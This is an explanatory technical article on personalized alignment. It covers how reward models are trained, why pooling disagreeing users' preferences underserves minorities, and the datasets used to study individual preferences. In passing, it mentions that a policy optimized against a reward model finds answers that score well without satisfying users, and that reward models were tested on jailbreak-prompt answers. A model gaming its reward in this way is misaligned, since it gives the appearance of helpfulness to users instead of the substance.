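# Per-user reward models and personalized alignment of language models

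## How preference training works, and why one reward model fails people who disagree

Personalized alignment means fitting a language model's behaviour to the preferences of one person or one group. Developers usually fit the model to the combined judgments of everyone who supplied training data. The main tool of personalized alignment is the per-user reward model. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked the question, while a per-user reward model's score also depends on the user.

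The case for per-user reward models rests on people wanting different things from an answer. One score works for everyone if they broadly agree, but if they want opposite things, it lands somewhere between their preferences, and the trained model may suit only the larger group. Working out how much people lose this way, and when they lose nothing, mostly takes arithmetic and a rough understanding of how the training works.

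### From preference pairs to a trained model

After pretraining on a huge body of text, a language model does little except continue text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

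Three further steps turn such a model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example questions with good answers to teach it the form of a reply. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. OpenAI set this pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, using roughly 10,000 examples for the question-and-answer training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final adjustment. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being adjusted is called the policy.

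RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which takes a growing share of the computing. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure, and sensible people differ on these.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, so it can still be bad or even incorrect. Some developers also ask how strongly the person prefers it (Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale), but they usually reduce the response to a win or loss before training. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

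To get from wins and losses to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. Then:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 4 means 98%. The rule therefore allows people to choose inconsistently, but less often when their preference is stronger. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. A choice between A and B therefore gives information about the difference between their rewards, but not about the scale on which a person measures them, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning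 from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the training program scores both answers and computes a loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, and so finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula includes the prompt and the two answers but not the person who chose between them.

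In the final step the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the score is only a stand-in for satisfaction, and a strong optimizer finds answers that score well without pleasing anyone. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

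maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β controls the size of the penalty for moving. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When β is small, even a small difference in reward can change the policy's behaviour a lot.

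Four related techniques recur throughout the field. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and returns the one with the highest reward. Low-rank adapters are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while the large model stays frozen, so one model can use a different adapter for each user. In-context learning puts examples of the user's past choices, or the user's stated wishes, in the prompt and changes no parameters.

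### A population split sixty to forty

Take one prompt with two answers, a concise one and a detailed one. Sixty percent of users prefer the concise answer, with a reward gap of 2, so each of them picks it 88% of the time. The other forty percent prefer the detailed answer just as strongly, so each of them picks the concise one only 12% of the time. Pool the choices and the concise answer wins

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 57.6%

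of comparisons. A single reward model has to explain that figure with a single gap, and the gap that gives 57.6% is about 0.31. The fitted model looks nearly indifferent between the two answers, although every user cares a good deal. Poddar and colleagues open with the same situation, one group wanting detail and another wanting brevity, and a Bradley–Terry model that rates the two answers about equally.

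The fitting procedure worked correctly here. A population in which every person was nearly indifferent, with a gap of 0.31, would produce the same 57.6%, so we cannot tell the two populations apart from the pooled data. Collecting more of the same data only makes the estimate of 0.31 more precise.

A small difference in reward can still produce an assistant that strongly favors one answer. Suppose the original model gives both answers equal probability. With β at 1, the optimized policy gives the concise answer 57.6% of the time. With β at 0.1, dividing the reward gap of 0.31 by β gives about 3.1, and the policy gives the concise answer 96% of the time, to every user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes this outcome for annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. In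 that example, training settles on directness, and the model serves people who value nuance poorly.

In the comparison of options below, a user counts as satisfied if the system gives the answer they would have picked on that occasion.

| How the system picks | Satisfied, among the 60% | Satisfied, among the 40% | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concise | 88% | 12% | 57.6% |
| Always detailed | 12% | 88% | 42.4% |
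| At random, concise 57.6% of the time | 56% | 44% | 51.2% |
| The answer each user prefers | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Mixing the answers at random lowers overall satisfaction from 57.6% to 51.2%, although it narrows the difference between the camps and so looks fairer than always being concise. Satisfaction falls because each member of the majority loses as much (32 points) as each member of the minority gains, and the majority has more members. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a 51 to 49 split in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a Google DeepMind paper. The system can leave either 49% of users unhappy all of the time or everybody unhappy about half of the time.

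They also state the general rule, as a game. A player must choose between two answers, and then a user turns up at random and judges the choice. Let z be the probability that this user prefers the first answer, and let E stand for the average over users. A player who must choose before seeing the user can do no better than max(E z, 1 − E z). A player who chooses after seeing the user gets E max(z, 1 − z), and

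E max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(E z, 1 − E z).

The inequality holds because, for any single user, the larger of z and 1 − z is at least as big as either of them, so its average over users is at least as big as the average of either. In the example, the left side is 88% and the right side is 57.6%. The two sides are equal when all users prefer the same answer, even if some prefer it strongly and others only slightly. So in a choice between two answers, a per-user model has an advantage only when users disagree about which answer is better.

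The inequality assumes that the player knows z once the user appears, but a real system has to guess it. In the 60/40 population, a system that sorts users into camps from little evidence must place more than 60% of them correctly to beat the crude policy of being concise with everyone. That threshold is not high, but a system can still fall below it.

With more than two answers, a single Bradley–Terry model may also be unable to fit the pooled preferences. Suppose the sixty percent assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and the forty percent assign 0, 2 and 4. In the pooled record, short beats medium 57.6% of the time, medium beats long 57.6% of the time, and short beats long 59.6% of the time. Each 57.6% figure corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.31. Gaps add up in a Bradley–Terry model, so short would have to beat long 64.9% of the time, and no set of three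 scores can reproduce all three figures. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the principle that a family of models can describe every individual in a population and still fail to describe the population.

### Pooled training as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows, for a broad class of cases, what a single reward model converges to when it cannot reproduce the data. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but does not appear in the reward model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing or the instruction a rater was following.

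Their theorem concerns training with unlimited data on pairs sampled evenly from the possible answers. Under those conditions the fitted rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count of an answer is its average probability of winning against the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over all b of P(a over b)

The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked lower. The model ranks answers the same way because, at the best fit, the share of wins it predicts for each answer equals the share that answer actually won. Otherwise, changing the answer's score would improve the fit. Higher scores mean higher predicted shares, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their win shares.

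In such an election, a minority's votes don't reflect how strongly it feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college, and whose customers are mostly well-off. The company asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for students from low-income families, so they prefer answers without it, and the trained chatbot stops mentioning it. As an illustration, suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 units because the grant decides whether they can afford college. Including the information is then worth an average of 3.2 units per student, yet answers that include it lose 80% of head-to-head comparisons with answers that don't.

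A Borda count replaces the value a person places on an answer with its rank among that person's options. A first choice counts the same whether the person mildly prefers it or their college education depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't call this simply a defect, because giving extreme preferences full weight would help the low-income students but would also give more influence to whichever part of the population holds the most extreme views, which could be dangerous.

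They also identify conditions under which pooling does not cause this harm. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently from one answer to the next, then pooled training ranks answers by their average value. Ordinary carelessness among raters can produce this kind of variation, but a split between rich and poor students over one particular topic does not. They prove that in the general case, no method can recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

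Under a Borda count, the minority's favorite answer can win. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one head to head. But B wins every comparison with C and 40% of those with A, so it averages 70% to A's 60% and the Borda count puts it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the Condorcet winner among the known failures that preference training inherits. Removing C from the comparisons would make A win, even though nobody receives C in either case. The choice of which answers to show raters is therefore part of the voting rule, even if developers don't think of it that way.

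The analogy with voting is limited because an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an endless range of answers, and that range shifts during training. But like voters in a Borda count, raters who understand the system can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked for hidden context in real data, using a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments, and one on both, then used each to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so 4% of the time. Pooling the judgments produced a compromise nobody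 had asked for, with the mixed model scoring the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

As a remedy, they trained reward models that return a range of possible values instead of a single number, with a wide range where raters' standards conflict. One version of this model, with each answer scored near the bottom of its range, cut the figure to 13% and judged helpfulness almost as accurately as before. This is useful for safety, but as Poddar and colleagues observe, it is not enough for personalization, because the range shows that people disagree about an answer but not which side the current user is on.

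Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" and ask how well a policy that suits this user serves the real ones. Their measure, distortion, is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter here called sharpness sets how consistently people's choices follow their utilities, with higher values meaning more consistent choices.

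If each user contributes one anonymous comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least about half the sharpness. At a sharpness of 5 the exact bound is 2.5, so for some population even the best method delivers only two-fifths of the attainable average. Standard RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least roughly equal to the sharpness, and it can grow exponentially once the penalty for drifting from the original model is included. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy, reaches the lower limit. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. The loss arises because the data doesn't show which choices came from the same person. With many choices from one known person, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers that person's utilities up to a constant, and the loss disappears.

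### What Arrow's theorem adds

Advocates of personalization often invoke a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet four modest-looking conditions at once. The collective ranking must be consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C. If everyone prefers A to B, it must place A above B. No single person may dictate it. And its order of A and B must depend only on how people rank A against B, not on where they rank C. The Borda count in the example above breaks the last condition.

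Gârbacea cites Arrow's theorem in support of personalized models but concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly. The theorem concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits numerical rewards to noisy choices. This difference matters because economists have long known that reasonable rules for combining preferences exist when the preferences are comparable quantities instead of bare rankings. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) fit a reward model to each rater and then merge the rewards by rules that satisfy six standard axioms. This approach still requires somebody to decide how to convert one person's units into another's, because Bradley–Terry data do not determine the conversion.

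The theorem therefore supports only the modest claim that any way of pooling preferences involves a decision about whose preferences count and how much, and that no technical refinement removes this decision. It does not prove that pooling is impossible or works badly, or that anyone should personalize. The main complaint does not depend on the theorem. The 60/40 example has only two answers, so simple majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but the forty percent are still badly served because everybody gets the same answer when different people could get different ones.

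### When one model is the better choice

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. This holds if the system already knows what each user wants, but can fail if the system has to learn those preferences.

Suppose a thousand people each make ten choices between a concise and a detailed answer, and this time all of them prefer the concise one with a reward gap of 2. Pooling their 10,000 choices gives an estimate within about a third of a percentage point of the true rate at which they choose the concise answer, 88%. A model fitted to one person's ten choices has a typical error of about ten points, with no offsetting benefit because there is no disagreement to capture. Barreto and colleagues show more generally that when users agree, a reward model that can tell them apart has no better best-case performance than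 one that cannot, and in general needs more training examples to get equally close to it.

This is the trade-off between bias and variance, and Park and colleagues frame the whole problem that way. A pooled model is stable but wrong about anyone unusual, while a model fitted to one person alone is right on average, but its estimates vary widely. Most practical designs share part of the model across users, so that each person's choices have to determine only a few numbers, such as the weights in a weighted sum of common scoring functions.

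A single policy can also be useful when users disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* mentions cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Individuals, groups and three kinds of pluralism

Park and colleagues describe personalizing reward models for individuals and for groups. In individual personalization, every user gets a separate set of parameters on top of a shared representation of answers. In group personalization, the system sorts users into clusters and fits one reward model to each cluster, which makes sense when no single user has supplied enough data. The clusters don't have to be defined in advance, because the algorithm searches for the clusters and reward models that together make the recorded choices most probable. It assigns each user to the cluster whose model best predicts that user's choices.

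Two clusters capture all the disagreement in the 60/40 population. Real groups are less uniform, and a member who differs from the rest of their cluster is again a minority in a pool. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested clustering on 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. One pooled reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time. After they split the raters into two groups, the group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. The gain is about one point at most, and all three figures are barely better than chance, so the experiment is weak evidence for clustering.

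Individual and group personalization are among the proposals for serving people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) sorts these proposals into three kinds, and researchers still use its terms.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question at once. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinion that a society treats as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. For example, if a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, the model lays out the main positions. This approach suits advice because it encourages people to deliberate. However, it requires long answers, and a badly drawn window produces false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Early versions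 combined a base model with several models trained on particular communities and used a further model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the range.

A steerable model takes a perspective as an additional input and answers faithfully from it. For example, it can answer a question about meat from a Buddhist or a utilitarian perspective, as requested. Sorensen and colleagues count customization among the important uses of steerable models, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly treats personalization as a form of steerability, with a particular user's values as the perspective.

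A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If 30% of Brazilians think that eating meat is wrong, a model matched to Brazil gives that answer 30% of the time. Researchers want this property when they use a model to simulate a population, for instance to try out a survey before fielding it. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard preference training may reduce it. It is a poor ideal for a model helping an individual, because matching a population's proportions doesn't fit the answer to the person asking. The random mix in the table above did badly for the same reason.

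Per-user reward models are meant to achieve the steerable kind, and they share its difficulties. Somebody has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, since few people would want one that can be steered toward hatred of a group. Broad labels are another problem, because a model told only that a user is Catholic, Korean, or seventy years old is apt to produce a stereotype. A per-user reward model can work without such labels by learning from the user's own choices, but it then needs a record of those choices linked to the user's identity, or at least to a consistent pseudonym.

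## Where data on individual preferences come from

Most preference data cannot be used to train a per-user reward model because they don't show which annotator made each choice. Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments is typical. It contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't link each comparison to the annotator who made it (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

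Personalization needs a stable identity for each user and several choices from each. Ideally, many users also judge the same prompts. Suppose one person asks for a marathon training plan and picks the longer answer, while another asks for a synonym and picks the shorter one. Their choices may differ because of their tastes or just because they asked different questions, and we could tell which if both had judged both prompts.

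### Choices by real people

PRISM meets the first two of these needs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey in which they gave demographic details, described their values in a few sentences, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should always behave. They also used sliders to rate how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, fluency and creativity.

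The researchers then asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to the participant and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two answers at each later turn. This produced 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a pseudonym and a profile.

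Ratings show how much better one answer seemed than another, which a simple choice between them does not. But people use rating sliders differently, so a gap of twenty points may mean more to one person than to another. Kirk and colleagues also expect ratings to be somewhat noisier, because rating takes more thought than choosing.

All the participants in PRISM spoke English, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to keep answers to fifty words or fewer, so the dataset is little help in learning who prefers long answers. Because participants wrote their own prompts, only one person rated the answers to each prompt.

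Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also found that the answers people choose between are often too alike. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, people's choices can't show who wanted a religious one.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that leaned toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. Political scientists use these two dimensions to summarize differences in values around the world. People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the answers of the 21 models tested varied much less. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and matched only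 41% of people's preference scores. When a model produced four answers the usual way, by independent random sampling, only 15% of the sets on average included a traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by prompting one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%.

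They also tested whether varied answers help training. They generated new sets of answers to the PRISM prompts, had GPT-4o pick whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, and trained models on those picks. When the answers were drawn independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. When the answers were varied but came from a single model, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that a model learns little from choices between near-identical answers, but it doesn't show how well models learn from real people, because GPT-4o both labeled the training data and graded the results.

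Zhang and colleagues used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. For an opening prompt, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and a default one from Meta's Llama model. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The varied answers make disagreement easier to measure, but they may exaggerate how much people would disagree about an ordinary assistant's answers.

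PRISM and Community Alignment both paid their participants. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, shows what people ask of their own accord. Most visitors don't stay long, though. One public release has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) filtered this release for personalization. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, then prompts that left room for personal taste, then pairs on which five model judges disagreed. This left 131 users, under 1% of the original number. These users and 723 from PRISM make up a test set called PersonalRewardBench.

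| Dataset | People | Median comparisons per person | Several people per prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 | Yes, for 2,582 prompts |
| Chatbot Arena, after filtering | 131 | 7 | No, users write their own |

### Questions with the asker's own explanation

A choice shows which answer someone preferred but not what they were looking for. On the question site StackExchange, people often post a question as a title and then explain at length what they want to know. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) is a benchmark built from these posts. A language model first turns each explanation into a rubric, a list of about five points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. The system under test then receives the title and the asker's earlier posts, more than a hundred on average, but not the explanation. Another model grades the system's answer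 on each point. The benchmark has 2,830 test questions and about 24,000 for training.

Salemi and Zamani tested whether the histories are personal by replacing the asker's history with a random user's. Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.33 out of 1 with no history, 0.40 with the asker's own and 0.28 with a stranger's. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 0.468 to 0.471 with the asker's history, but a stranger's history still lowered its score. The largest gain, 39%, came from adding a planner, a model trained on the benchmark's rubrics to predict what the asker would want covered. Some of that gain may come from learning what StackExchange users want in general.

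The grading is also imperfect. Human raters and the automatic grader agreed on the better of two answers 73% of the time, and the raters were not the people who had asked the questions. Salemi and Zamani regard the original asker as the most reliable judge, but researchers can't bring the askers back for every study. People also leave things out of their posts, so an answer can cover every point in the rubric and still disappoint the asker.

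*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LaMP-QA for all its experiments. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, turned LaMP-QA's test questions into preference pairs by having a model write one answer that follows the rubric and one that avoids it. Su, Liu and colleagues, in *CoPA*, instead looked for cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus, and used them to build a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles. These cases are especially useful for testing personalization because a model that predicts the consensus gets them wrong.

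### Simulated users

Human choices are too slow and expensive to collect every time a researcher wants to try a new method, but simulated users can judge any number of answers. The researcher also sets the simulated users' preferences, and so can check whether a method has recovered them.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took 10,402 open-ended prompts and collected eight answers to each, one from each of eight leading models of the time. They scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights on those scores:

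r_user = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w₁₀ × r₁₀

The weights come from random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to one. The parameter α controls how even the weights are. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one of the ten reward models, so each user is close to a copy of a single model. Users' preferences become more alike as α grows, because the weights even out. The main experiments set α to 0.05.

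Another common method is to have a language model play a person with a given background. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for example, uses language models in place of readers of fact-checking explanations to produce training data without the cost of asking people. Such personas tend to agree with one another too much. When Zollo and colleagues had a reward model judge answers on behalf of 500 personas, a single answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts, compared with only about half for their own weighted users.

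Zollo and colleagues also compared their simulated population with a real one, since more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more realism. They used OpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the answers of a large and diverse sample of Americans, and measured how closely the simulated spread of answers to each question matched the real spread. The average score was 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match. No language model in the original OpinionQA study scored as high.

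This is a comparison of populations, and a simulation can match a population without matching anyone in it. Suppose half of all people like short answers, and the same half like formal ones. A simulation in which everyone who likes short answers dislikes formal ones could get both percentages right, yet none of its users would have the same preferences as a real person. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a difficult test bed for developing methods, and don't claim that these users faithfully model human behavior.

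Ryan and colleagues gave language models a PRISM participant's demographic details and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. The models were right 54 to 55% of the time, compared with 52 to 54% without the details. The researchers had selected pairs on which model judges disagree, so high scores were unlikely, but the results are still poor support for using demographic personas as substitutes for real individuals.

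Methods that work on simulated users can also work on people. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), language models simulated the users, and a personalized reward model needed only five choices from a new user to outperform a standard one. In a test with real users, GPT-4o's personalized answers beat its default answers 67% of the time. This result is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show whether the simulated users chose as real ones would.

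AlignX, a large dataset by Li and colleagues, is harder to classify. It draws on forum discussions and includes a description of each user along 90 preference dimensions, which its creators extracted. *POPI* (2025) used AlignX to test a method for summarizing users, but could check only how well it predicted the labeled choices. Judging whether a newly written answer suits a user would require a trustworthy description of that user, which AlignX lacks.

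Simulated users can also make a method look better than it is by sharing its assumptions. Each PersonalLLM user rates answers by a weighted sum of ten scores, which favors methods that model people the same way. In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues used synthetic users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. These users always choose the answer with the higher total, with none of the inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry model allows for. Barreto and colleagues also tried existing reward models as stand-ins for users, but suspect that some of the disagreement between individuals was lost because each model already averages over many people.

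### Many raters or many answers from each

A developer who can afford a fixed number of comparisons has to decide how many people to ask. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that helps with this decision. A reward model's loss on its training data is an estimate of its loss across the whole population of users, and the bound limits how far off that estimate can be. If m raters each judge n pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

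(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss here runs from 0 to 1. W, the within-user variation, is how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same user, averaged over users. B, the between-user variation, is how much the average loss varies from user to user.

The number of answers per rater, n, affects only the term W/n. Collecting more answers from the same raters shrinks this term toward zero but leaves B unchanged, so the bound levels off at a floor, because the developer learns nothing about anyone else. Adding raters has no such limit, and for large m the bound falls in proportion to 1/√m.

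To see the size of the effect, take W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and a 95% probability. These values are only an illustration.

| Raters (m) | Answers from each (n) | Total answers | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

A thousand people who answer one question each give a tighter bound than a hundred people, no matter how many questions each of them answers. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when each person gives only one (n = 1).

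This bound applies to a reward model fixed in advance. A second version, for the model that training selects, has the same form with an extra term that grows only with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models training could have selected. Developers can therefore use a fairly rich class of models without needing vastly more raters.

The advice is best read as a recommendation to recruit many people to learn what users have in common, and to ask each of them enough questions to learn how they differ. Collecting only one answer from each person would be a mistake. The bound limits the error in measuring a model's loss, but an accurately measured loss can still be high. With one answer per rater, the rater's identity is useless because there is no second answer to connect it to. The data are then no better than the anonymous comparisons analyzed by Gölz and colleagues, where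 every training method can go badly wrong. Barreto and colleagues also assume, when they extend their theory to new users, that the system can obtain a set of choices from each one.

To fit one particular user, a system needs that user's own choices. In the experiments by Barreto and colleagues, this took between 10 and 50 choices, though a system that picks its questions well may need fewer. Among the datasets above, only Community Alignment has a median above that range. The median user in the filtered Chatbot Arena data supplied seven comparisons, and researchers must set some of those aside to test their predictions. PRISM's median is 19, but those comparisons provide less information than their number suggests, since several usually come from the same conversation.

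### What different signals reveal

A record of which answer someone chose doesn't show why they chose it, for example whether it was for the content or the tone. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. The written explanations in Community Alignment help, but most systems won't have such explanations.

Demographic details are easy to collect, but they predict a user's preferences less accurately than past choices do. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, picked the preferred answer 54.4% of the time with no information about the user and 53.9% with their demographics. With a few informative examples of the user's past choices, it reached 57.8%. Three existing methods that train on users' histories were also more accurate than using demographics at every model size tested, by up to about four percentage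 points, although the training itself may explain part of that advantage.

The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, is an exception. It scored 55.0% with demographics and no more than 52.2% with descriptions and examples drawn from the user's history, probably because a small model can't make much use of that history. A user's history contains more information than their demographics, but a system has to be capable enough to extract it, and the advantage on these difficult pairs is only a few points.

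A system could also ask people what they want. PRISM can be used to check how well this works, because participants rated the importance of various qualities in the survey and later rated the same qualities as reasons for preferring a particular model. The two sets of ratings correlate only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may partly explain this.

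Ryan and colleagues studied the same question starting from users' choices. Their system writes a short description of each user based on past choices, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the description matched what that user had said they wanted. With the largest model, it matched 56% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% when descriptions were paired with random users. So stated wishes and choices overlap, but not by much. It isn't obvious which one a system should trust when they conflict. A person who asks for brevity and then picks long answers may be wrong about their own taste, or the long answers may have been more accurate.

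Edits could resolve some of this ambiguity, because a user who rewrites an answer shows exactly what they would change. But editing takes effort, which is partly why Ryan and colleagues preferred to learn from choices. Ordinary conversation takes no extra effort. The closest equivalent in these datasets is the StackExchange histories in LaMP-QA, which contain a person's questions and explanations but no choices between answers. These histories clearly helped Gemma 2 but barely helped GPT-4o-mini, so it is still uncertain how much a system can learn from conversation alone.

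### No record of the same people over months

The largest gap is the lack of a public record of real people using an assistant over months. PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the task, and the researchers collected all the data between November 22 and December 22, 2023. LaMP-QA has much longer user histories, but they consist of forum posts written for other people. Ryan and colleagues note that a company could draw on hundreds of conversations with each user, and that real data on this scale "does not yet exist in academia".

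Without such records, outside researchers can't tell whether a preference inferred in March still holds in September, or whether months of personalized answers change what a person wants. Running PRISM for longer wouldn't have answered the second question, because none of its 21 models was personalized. Zollo and colleagues suggest simulating users whose preferences shift over time, but whoever builds the simulation would lack the evidence needed to decide how those preferences shift.

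## Rewards built as weighted sums of shared features

Few people will ever make enough choices to train a reward model from scratch. In the simulated tests of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a model fitted to one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. The median participant in Community Alignment made 67. The usual way around this shortage is to share most of the model and learn only a few weights for each user:

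r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y) = λ_u1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_uJ × φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The reward features φ_1 to φ_J are scoring functions that all users share, and the user vector λ_u holds one user's weights on them. Suppose there are two features, conciseness and formality. A user with the vector (2, −1) likes concise answers and mildly dislikes formal ones, and a weight of zero would mean indifference. Under the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two answers matters, so if d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), then

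P(user u picks A over B) = sigmoid(λ_u · d)

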